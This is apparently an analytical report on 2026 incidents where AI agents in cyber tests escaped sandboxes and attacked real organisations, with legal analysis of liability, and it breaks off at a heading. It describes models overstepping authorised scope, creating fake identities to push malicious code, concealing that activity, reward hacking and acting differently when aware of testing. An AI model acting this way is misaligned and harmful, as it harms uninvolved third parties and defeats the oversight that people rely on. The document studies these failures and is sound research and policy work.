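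Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a borderline case. It reached the code-hosting site GitHub during a test by the startup Frontier Security. In *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, Ticong (2026) reports a dispute over whether the model or the sandbox was at fault. Anyone could already download Kimi K3, so the incident provides little evidence about unreleased models. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

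### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In the case that AISI reported on 4 August, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI had also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. The agents had to break into three connected practice networks and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

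AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 counts as unreleased here because Anthropic offered it only through the invitation-only Project Glasswing, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

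In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to persuade other people to run malicious code by sending them messages and files. GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were milder. It used a credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public view and exposed a server holding attack code to the internet, though OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

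The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. A member of the public who received a suspicious file opened it in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. The institute found no real-world harm, although it acknowledged some limited effects. That finding seems right if harm means damage to systems, but strangers still had to deal with an attempt to deceive them.

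AISI had given some of the agents faulty instructions that led them to believe there was no solution within the exercise. This only partly explains why agents went out of scope, because they also did so in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

Evidence from outsiders makes it unlikely that the summer's incidents were a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, a suspicion that the law firm Pinsent Masons attributes to some commentators. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and GitHub confirmed that the agents in AISI's test had broken its terms of service.

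### A faulty test or a faulty model

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.) The instructions had said there was no internet, so Claude assumed the real systems it found were part of the exercise. Anthropic called this belief arguably reasonable, noting that such exercises often include realistic details. It was also somewhat reassured that the most recent of the three models had stopped by itself.

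Irregular said its incident revealed nothing particularly notable about the capabilities or behaviour of any specific model, because the site was poorly protected and most leading models could have exploited it. That is a good reason not to be impressed by the models' hacking skill, but it doesn't explain why a model that could break into a stranger's site did so.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and found two forms of misalignment, meaning conduct that departs from what the developer intends. These were biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively in favour of what it is already doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that its July claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, because they relied on what Claude said it believed.

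The record of the Mythos 5 run shows why the earlier account was insufficient. Early on, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable, but it then decided that the internet it was using was probably simulated. It could recognise signs of a real system, but rarely did so while pursuing the task. When Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run separately, the copies judged 79% of it to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

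### Rerunning the record with altered evidence

Anthropic used resampling to test whether a better reading would have changed what the model did, since biased reading alone does not show this. It cut the record of a run at a chosen action, edited what the model had just seen or been told, and had the model continue from that point many times. In longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the computers being attacked. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its targets were fake, evidence that they were real should have made it attack less often.

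Adding evidence of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package raised the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the rate at which it acted outside the exercise stayed at around 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet changed that rate. With that statement in place, the model never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so.

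Mythos 5 held back when it was certain that a system was real, but not when it only strongly suspected this. A false belief therefore explains at most part of the behaviour. A careful person who thought there was a good chance of attacking a real company would stop and check.

A reminder of which systems were in scope also helped, but the effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was its most recent input, and 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity makes it more likely to continue.

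The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth had different problems. Opus 4.7 already treated its target as real, so more evidence of this made no difference, and its behaviour depended instead on authorisation.

| What Anthropic added to the Opus 4.7 record | Share of continuations in which the model acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | About 67% |
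| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission, the model answered yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model said every time that it did not. The model had treated a system as permitted because the system was reachable and the name matched.

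The internal research model's decision to stop, which had seemed reassuring in July, was mostly luck. When Anthropic reran the record from the moment the model recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would need about 120 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped. If the decisions are strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth. The model stopped much more reliably when its instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, always doing so within four turns of finding that its target had gone.

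These experiments have weaknesses. A model that picks up a record halfway through is continuing harmful behaviour that has already begun, the edited evidence may look artificial, and other AI models did much of the grading. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, and the case against the July account rests mainly on such comparisons. Anthropic also tried to read the models' internal states for signs that they doubted their own statements. Those results support the same conclusion, but Anthropic considers them weak.

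AISI's test is useful additional evidence because the internet connection was intentional and Mythos 5 still attacked outsiders. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran versions of that test in simulation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar, though less prominent, results in models from other developers. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic also examined the AISI case and, in October, found severe overreach and dishonesty.

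Anthropic maintains that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and nothing in the later findings contradicts this. That explanation still holds, but it covers only how the models could reach outside organisations. They attacked those organisations because of misalignment. Fixing either problem would have prevented most of the harm in these cases, but only better conduct by the model will help when the next sandbox fails unexpectedly.

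Anthropic did not find a single root cause in training, but it now believes that one training decision was a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Staff found the version without those exercises much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic chose it. The company now believes that leaving the exercises out probably made Mythos 5 worse than Anthropic's later models.

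### Repeating the scenario with newer models

Seven runs are too few to show how a model usually behaves, so Anthropic built a simulation of the problem. It gives the model a faulty capture-the-flag exercise on an imitation of the internet, and the only solution lies outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did any of several things, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

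Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Both did much better than Mythos 5, but not clearly better than the earlier Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which scored 21% and 22% even though both had attacked real organisations. Anthropic has reservations about using the test to rank its models so finely, but the results give little support to the hope that models will behave better simply because they are more advanced.

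Anthropic is cautious about applying the rates to the real world. An automated tester tries to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates, and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. The newer models also caused severe harm only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. A model that breaks into a company because it correctly recognises the company as simulated may not be a danger to a real one.

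That defence is less persuasive because the incidents show that models sometimes can't tell a simulation from reality. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model says it knows it is in one. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. If they did better because they were aware of being tested, the lower rates are weak evidence of what they would do to a real stranger.

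Anthropic also built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack carried it out in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's view that reward hacking was a main cause of its incident, though it doesn't show that reward hacking caused Anthropic's.

### How often it happened

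In its first review, Anthropic looked at 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. The six are not independent, because in four of them Opus 4.7 attempted the same exercise and attacked the same company.

The review also missed the fourth incident. Anthropic wanted to publish quickly and relied on an AI agent to search the records, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts, which included the fourth incident, in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no further cases of similar or greater severity. Many of the 481 million transcripts come from training and other work unrelated to hacking,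 so seven in 481 million would not be a meaningful rate.

Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. AISI's figure is ten in 122, or about 8%. AISI counted any unsanctioned action, not only successful break-ins, but its rate is probably higher mainly because of the test conditions. Its agents had open internet access and a hard task, and more than a third of the runs used Mythos 5. Anthropic's total includes many runs in which the model had no reason to look beyond the exercise. A laboratory planning a similar test with a strong new model and a task that may be impossible should therefore expect a risk well above one in 23,500, though no one has published enough data to estimate how far above.

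Even the lower rate is worrying because laboratories run so many tests. Irregular says that checking models before one release usually takes thousands of simulations or more, often within two or three days.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

Nobody told these models to attack outsiders, and nobody at the laboratories or testing organisations chose the victims, so a norm against ordering attacks on systems without the owner's consent would have made no difference. The attacks happened under test conditions that people at these organisations did choose. They removed safeguards, set tasks that were sometimes impossible, said too little about what was off limits, and either allowed internet access or wrongly assumed there was none. Most of these choices were normal practice, and testers had good reasons for some of them, but norms that protect outsiders have to apply to them because they are the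 decisions people actually made.

A laboratory that ran a test in January can fairly argue that it should not be blamed for behaviour nobody foresaw. This defence is weaker for OpenAI in July, because one of its teams had seen agents getting disallowed internet access in late May, although the leaders handling the later security response did not understand what that meant. AISI admits that it did not revisit its policy on internet access quickly enough as models improved. After the summer's disclosures, no laboratory can call this kind of behaviour unforeseeable.

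The models' own restraint is too unreliable to replace those precautions. Some agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but others took part, and reminders of scope soon lost much of their effect on Mythos 5. In AISI's worst case, the malicious code stayed out because of the judgement of a software maintainer who had never agreed to take part in a test.

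## Checking that the work is lawful

Before an offensive run, a laboratory's lawyer needs to know whose computers the model may reach and who has agreed to it. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal law against hacking. Congress wrote it in the 1980s with human intruders in mind. How it applies is fairly clear when a model studies a copy of Firefox or attacks a bank at the bank's request, but not when a model breaks into a company nobody told it to attack.

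### The offences in the CFAA

The CFAA protects almost any machine connected to the internet. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) names three offences that the summer's break-ins might involve, listed first in this table. The Act also has two lesser damage offences.

| Section of the Act | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Getting information from a computer without authorisation, or by exceeding authorised access | Intentional access |
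| (a)(4) | Using such access to further a fraud and obtain something of value | Knowing access, with intent to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending code or commands that damage a computer | Knowing transmission and intentional damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Entering without authorisation and causing damage | Intentional access, recklessness about damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Entering without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intentional access only |

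"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems. Opus 4.7 changed or deleted a real company's user records during a test, which would count as damage. Copying a database without altering it may not, but the victim's reasonable costs of investigating and repairing the system count as "loss".

A prosecutor can prove either of the two lesser offences without showing that anyone meant to do damage. Both still require intentional access, so carelessness alone is never enough. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the main access offence, and the Senate committee explained that it did not want to punish people who open someone else's files by accident.

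Victims can also sue under the Act, usually if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. They have to prove a violation, including the required state of mind. They can't sue under the Act for negligent design of software or hardware, so a company whose complaint is that a laboratory built a sandbox that didn't contain its model will need to rely on state law.

### What counts as permission

The CFAA does not define "without authorization". In ordinary cases the phrase means that nobody entitled to give permission has done so. A person "exceeds authorized access" by using permitted access to obtain or alter information they are not entitled to obtain or alter.

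The Supreme Court interpreted the second phrase narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court ruled by six votes to three that he had not broken the CFAA, because the Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to see.

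The penetration tester in the clinic example may attack the booking site but not the payroll system. Opening a medical record out of curiosity, when the tester is permitted to access it, may break the contract and privacy law, but after *Van Buren* it is not a CFAA offence. Entering the payroll system probably is an offence, but the Court left open whether limits on access count if they appear only in contracts or policies, without a technical barrier. This matters because a scope agreement is usually only a written limit, and the tester's password may well work on payroll. Until a court settles the point, a laboratory should assume that written limits count.

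The law is clearer about information that anyone can see. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states held that collecting data from public web pages probably doesn't breach the Act, because access to them isn't restricted. A model that strays onto a public website may therefore have left its scope without breaking this law. The same reasoning doesn't cover a model that logs in with a stolen password, even if the password was easy to find.

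### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors to decline charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against people doing good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use what they learn primarily to improve the safety of the class of devices or services the computer belongs to, or of their users. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owners of those devices or services does not qualify.

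A search for Firefox flaws that ends in a report to Mozilla fits this definition well, but a capability test fits poorly, because the definition includes the word "solely" and the test's main purpose is to measure the model. Keeping working exploits to train the next model is also a problem, because the laboratory is then using what it learned for something other than the security of the software. The definition doesn't matter for work on the laboratory's own machines, because that work involves no unauthorised access to excuse.

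The policy guides federal prosecutors but doesn't grant immunity. Defendants can't enforce it in court, and the department can change it. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges, so a later administration could prosecute conduct that the current one would ignore. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors, foreign governments or the owner of the computer. A laboratory that wants to probe other people's live servers would therefore still need the owners' permission, however useful the research.

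### Locks, licences and export rules

Taking software apart on one's own machine avoids most of the CFAA but raises copyright issues. Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, which can include the encryption on a phone's operating system. The Library of Congress grants temporary exemptions every three years. The current exemption for good-faith security research runs until October 2027 and covers lawfully acquired devices, as well as computer systems whose owner has agreed to the research. It defines such research in nearly the same way as the Justice Department's policy, with the same difficulty over "solely", and it gives no protection against other laws.

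The exemption covers bypassing a lock but not supplying others with tools made for that purpose, which section 1201 forbids separately. A laboratory may therefore be free to have a model bypass a phone's protections in-house, but not to give the resulting program to a customer.

Software licences can add restrictions beyond those in the law. Open-source licences permit study and modification, so searching Linux or Firefox raises no licence problem. Many commercial licences ban reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions without its source code). Breaking such a term is normally grounds for a contract claim, not a criminal charge. According to the Harvard law journal JOLT Digest, the court in *Oracle v. Rimini Street* held that using a forbidden method to take data does not violate California's anti-hacking law if the taker is generally allowed to take that data. A bug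 bounty programme can solve the licence problem if the laboratory follows the programme's rules.

Export law applies once exploits or the tools for making them leave the country. Under rules that took effect in 2022, the US Commerce Department controls software specially designed to generate, deliver or command intrusion software, along with technology for developing it. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The rules do not cover vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and a licence exception permits many other transfers, with restrictions on foreign governments and certain countries.

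Sending a bug report to a maintainer in Germany is therefore unlikely to cause legal trouble, but a lawyer needs to review the plan before a lab sends a foreign contractor an automated system that turns bugs into exploits. How the rules treat the model itself is less clear. A general-purpose model is hard to describe as specially designed for intrusion, but that description better fits a specialised variant such as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

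Criminal liability is harder to establish for copyright and export offences than for most others. Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that criminal statutes usually require a person to know the facts that make their conduct criminal, while these offences may require them to know that the conduct is unlawful. Engineers who go ahead after a lawyer tells them a transfer needs a licence are therefore in a much worse position than engineers who never asked. Not asking is still a bad strategy, because the government can impose civil penalties for export violations without proving wilfulness.

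### Britain and the European Union

A model that gets onto the internet may reach a server in any country, so complying with American law is not enough. OpenAI's agents, for example, took data from Australian government websites, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they make a computer do something, intending to gain access they know is unauthorised. They need not have a particular computer in mind, so having no chosen target would not be a defence for someone who tells a model to break into any computer it can find. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised.

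The Act came into force without a general defence for security research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and report flaws under certain safeguards. His statement gives researchers no legal protection, so a laboratory planning such work in Britain should check whether Parliament has legislated since then.

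The EU's *Directive 2013/40/EU* on attacks against information systems requires member states to make it a crime to intentionally access a system without right by getting past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Its preamble excludes people who did not know that their access was unauthorised and people whom a company has asked to test its systems. National laws differ beyond that minimum. Since 2023, Belgium has protected researchers who meet strict conditions, including prompt reporting.

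The directive also makes companies liable when poor supervision by someone in a leading position allowed a person under the company's authority to commit an offence for its benefit. This comes closer to covering a badly run test than anything in the CFAA, but it still requires that a person, not a model, committed the offence.

### A model studying a local copy of a browser

Suppose a laboratory has an unreleased model look for flaws in a copy of Firefox, inside a container with no internet connection. The laboratory owns the computer and has authorised the access, and nobody obtains information from anyone else's machine. The first element of every CFAA offence is therefore missing, and the British and EU offences don't apply for the same reason. Mozilla publishes the source code under a licence that permits this kind of study, and there is no access control to bypass.

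With a closed-source browser the laboratory also has to check the licence and section 1201, but the hacking laws still do not apply unless the model connects to the maker's servers, for example to test whether a flaw in the browser also gives access to the company's accounts system. Owning a copy of the software doesn't give the laboratory permission to attack the maker's computers, so the lawyer should ask what the program contacts when it runs.

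### A contracted penetration test

In a penetration test, the model enters computers that belong to someone else, so the test's legality depends on authorisation. The lawyer has to check that the person signing the contract can authorise testing of every system in the scope. A clinic may own its booking data, for example, but it can't consent for the cloud company that owns the server or the firm that runs the payment page.

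In 2019, two security testers went to jail in Iowa over a dispute about who could authorise their work. The state court administration had hired their firm, Coalfire, to test courthouses, including their physical security, and a sheriff arrested them inside the Dallas County courthouse. They had a document authorising the work, but the sheriff argued that the building belonged to the county and the state could not permit a break-in. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later. Those charges came under burglary law, but the same dispute can arise over a shared server.

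If the model goes beyond the scope agreed with the client, its access may exceed the authorisation, although *Van Buren* left open whether contracts and policies can limit authorisation or only technical barriers can. Anyone at the laboratory who knows the model has left the scope and tells it to continue has acted intentionally. If nobody knew, the client may have a good contract claim, but a prosecutor will struggle to prove a crime.

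### A sandboxed run that reaches a stranger

The Hugging Face break-in meets most of the elements of the basic access offence. The servers were protected computers, the agents obtained private data from them, and Hugging Face had not agreed to the access. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) has no doubt that a person who knowingly did this through an unknown vulnerability would break the CFAA and similar state laws. But the offence also requires intent, and it is hard to find a person who *intentionally* accessed the servers.

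At a Senate hearing in September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for treating the matter as a crime. He said the published reports would read like an indictment with a confession in it if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, contrasts this with the view of Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, who would not pursue a CFAA charge under the current statute. The department's guidance requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

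Bailey's argument is stronger under current law. Ohm's substitution of an employee for the model shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds the missing element of intent, because a court can examine an employee's state of mind and a company can be criminally liable for what its employees do at work. A model is not a legal person. The engineers who started the run meant it to attack practice software, and on the public evidence none of them meant it to enter Hugging Face. No court had ruled on how to assess intent in such a case when Ballard Spahr considered the question in August.

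A recent ruling on commercial AI agents doesn't settle the question either. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a hacking claim against Perplexity, whose agent acts on Amazon's website for Perplexity's users. The court reasoned that the user who gives the agent a task there, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. In an internal test, the laboratory is both developer and user, so it can't argue that a customer accessed the computers. But the ruling concerned an agent that users had sent to Amazon, whereas nobody had sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face.

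### Whether prior warnings change the answer

The attorney Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident can say it didn't know what its models might do. After several incidents, Kajunju argued, another one is at least "knowing". OpenAI had some warning before July. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a blog post, points out that a paper on ExploitGym, the benchmark in use during the break-in, appeared in May with OpenAI co-authors. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 of them did not count because the model had used a vulnerability other than the assigned one.

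The ExploitGym paper is modest evidence that OpenAI's staff knew of the risk in July. It showed that models take routes their testers didn't plan, but finding a second flaw in a practice program is very different from breaking out of the laboratory. One OpenAI team saw agents getting disallowed internet access in late May, which was a better warning. OpenAI discovered another attack from May only after July, so that attack isn't evidence of what its staff knew in July, but it is relevant to every later test.

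Warnings could establish knowledge under the doctrine of wilful blindness, which the Supreme Court described in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. OpenAI ran the July tests without the software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. That would matter a great deal if someone had left the software off to avoid learning of a break-in, but there is no public evidence of that motive.

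Knowing about a risk may not amount to intent. Anthropic's first review found about one break-in per 23,500 runs. At that rate, 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of producing at least one, assuming the runs are independent. AISI's test found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of runs, and at that rate 50 runs would have a 99% chance of producing at least one. A laboratory that knowingly repeated such conditions would be close to certain that something would go wrong, and lawyers often treat near-certainty about a result as intent. But the laboratory would not know which run would go wrong, what the model would do or whose computer it would affect. Courts usually treat this kind of statistical knowledge as recklessness. A construction company, for example, can predict that accidents will happen across a thousand building sites without intending them. Recklessness about access is not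 enough for any of the CFAA offences.

Once someone sees the model inside a stranger's system, a prosecutor can describe a decision to let it continue as intentional. The same applies if an investigator later uses credentials the model stole to log in and see what it reached. A laboratory's lawyer should make sure that staff know this before the run begins.

British law leaves a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya asks in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm. Such an offence would fit the summer's events much better than a strained reading of "intentionally". The main difficulty would be defining reckless testing without deterring the tests that reveal what models can do.

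### Negligence and other civil claims

To win a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the laboratory owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused the harm. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to enter its computers. Prior warnings matter much more in a negligence claim, because they help show whether the laboratory could have foreseen the harm.

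American judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a laboratory plans 10,000 runs, which together carry the 35% risk of a break-in worked out above, and a break-in would cost its victim $1 million (an invented figure). The expected loss is $350,000, so any precaution that would prevent the break-in for less than that is worth taking. Cutting the internet connection properly, or paying someone to watch the runs, would often cost much less.

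Proving carelessness doesn't guarantee compensation. California's courts generally refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses, and in 2019 the state's Supreme Court applied that rule to businesses near a huge gas leak. If a model destroyed a company's data, the company may be able to argue that it suffered property damage, but this would be harder for a company that only paid for an investigation. *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct* (Ritti, 2026) raises the possibility of copyright claims over downloaded code. These avoid the problem of intent, because infringement doesn't require it. But courts usually ask who carried out the copying, which is again disputed when the agent is autonomous.

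Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim.

The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) relies on AB 316 in a suit it filed against OpenAI on 29 September. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law and wants a court order against further unauthorised access, but not damages. Hugging Face is not a party, so LASST has to show harm to itself, and it says it diverted staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The suit's weak point is that California's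 anti-hacking offences generally require a person to act knowingly, and AB 316 removes a defence without proving that anyone at OpenAI knew.

### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the state's own case, the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, in San Francisco on 16 November. It rests on two civil statutes and does not depend on the anti-hacking law in the same way. One statute lets public authorities stop a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers a community at large. The other, the Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair or misleading business practices.

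On the nuisance claim, California argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, with safeguards removed and without proper oversight. On the deception claim, it says OpenAI assured the public that such tests took place under strict control and constant oversight while failing to follow its own policies. The state also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to dismiss because it comes from OpenAI, but it could include anything from a brief unplanned connection to the attack on Hugging Face.

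The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. The difference would be crucial in a criminal trial, because OpenAI could have ignored only signs it had noticed. It matters less in this suit, because missing obvious signs also supports the argument that OpenAI's oversight was inadequate.

According to Stanciuc, California wants an injunction, an order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation. The penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. Counting each of 80 incidents would make it $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, while counting each of a million misled Californians would make it $2.5 billion. Unless the count is very high, the injunction is likely to matter more than the penalty, because it could put a judge in charge of how OpenAI runs its tests.

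*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state seems to be singling it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. A spokesperson said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general. OpenAI is right that other laboratories' models broke into real organisations, but a common practice can still be careless, and American courts have long refused to treat industry custom as a complete defence. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted documents.

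In early December the suit was less than three weeks old, and no ruling on its claims had been reported. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed four days before it, began a separate and broader private case. Four non-profits in that case seek an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, and cite the summer's break-ins as one sign of a much larger danger.

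### Criminal inquiries

Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it detected the intrusion, according to the legal news site Above the Law. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler identifies the agency as the FBI. The FBI declined to comment in July, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). No one had publicly confirmed a criminal investigation by early December, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since federal investigators rarely confirm one. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka notes that Hugging Face's co-founder believed there was no malicious intent. This would not prevent a prosecution, but it would make one less attractive.

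The publicly known official inquiries have used other powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer-protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). A group of 15 states has demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

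### Laboratory and testing contractor

When a contractor runs the test, a court has to decide whose carelessness caused the harm. Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the live internet connection in its tests. That counts against criminal intent at both companies, but it doesn't rule out negligence, because a careful company might have checked.

On the published facts, Irregular controlled the test environment, and Anthropic controlled the models and their safeguards. Anthropic says the missing safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and a victim's lawyer would quote that statement as evidence that leaving them out helped cause the harm. California courts can divide fault among defendants by percentage, but each defendant may have to pay all of a victim's economic losses and then recover the others' shares from them.

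The contract between the laboratory and the contractor can settle who ultimately pays, who must verify that the network is closed, who watches the run and who may stop it. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their agreements with testing firms and sandbox providers require notice of an incident that starts in the supplier's environment and reaches the company's own. A third party whose server the model enters has not signed any of these contracts, so a clause making only the contractor liable would not stop that party from suing the laboratory.

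## Deciding whether lawful work should be done

A laboratory can legally do a good deal of offensive work. It can search any open-source program for flaws, build exploits on its own machines, and send a volunteer maintainer fifty reports in a morning. University computer scientists faced similar choices about lawful work long before AI laboratories did, and they have written guidance on how to make them.

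### The four principles of the Menlo Report

*The Menlo Report* (2012), by Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, adapted the ethics of medical research to computing. It took three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, a founding document on research with human subjects, and added a fourth. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the report, which was meant for companies as well as universities.

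Respect for persons means that people take part voluntarily, after learning the risks. It also covers people who are not studied but are affected by the research. When a laboratory searches a copy of Firefox, Mozilla's engineers have to deal with the reports, and Firefox's users are exposed if a flaw leaks. Consent for one purpose does not count for another, so a client that agreed to a penetration test has not agreed to let the laboratory train a model on the results. An ethics board can waive consent under four conditions from US federal rules. The risk must be minimal, the waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, the research must be impracticable without the waiver, and the subjects should get more information afterwards where appropriate.

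Under the principle of beneficence, researchers weigh probable harms against probable benefits for everyone affected. Only benefits to society count, which is a demanding rule for a company because it can count fixing a flaw but not the publicity from finding it. Researchers should also prepare for accidents, for example by listing whom they would need to notify.

Justice requires that the burdens of research fall mainly on people who stand to benefit, and that researchers not choose subjects for convenience. Laboratories have a good reason to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, because so much depends on it. But they also choose it partly because the code is free to download, and that convenience does not justify the choice.

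The fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, requires transparency and accountability as well as compliance with the law. A laboratory would have to document its methods and ethical reasoning and make them available as far as it safely can.

None of this binds a private company. EPIC (2012), a privacy group, objected that the principles were unenforceable and gave individuals few rights, and urged the department to follow privacy law instead. That objection still holds, but security conferences do use the principles to judge papers.

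### The flawed Linux patches

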